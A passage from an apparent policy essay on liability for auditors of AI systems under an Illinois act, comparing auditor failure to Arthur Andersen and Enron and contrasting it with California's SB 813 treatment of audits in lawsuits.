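The lead auditor in Illinois must sign the report and certify the results, but the act's fines apply to developers. An auditor who signed a false report might face a lawsuit under other laws, or lose clients. The Transparency Coalition cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron. The risk of such a severe punishment did not deter the firm. The false accounts became public once Enron had to report large losses and correct its past earnings. Larkfield could leave out three bad test results for years without a comparable event exposing its auditor.

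Making auditors pay for every disaster would go too far. Few audit firms could survive a claim for catastrophic harm, as the Illinois act defines it. The most qualified might refuse the work, or write reports with so many caveats that readers would learn nothing from them. It would be fairer to hold auditors liable for carelessness or dishonesty, such as certifying logs they had never opened.

The developer also needs to remain responsible after a clean audit. If an audit protected the developer from lawsuits, the developer would have even more reason to look for a lenient auditor. California avoided this in SB 813, which lets a court consider an audit when someone sues over harm from an AI system but doesn't require the court to treat the audit as conclusive.
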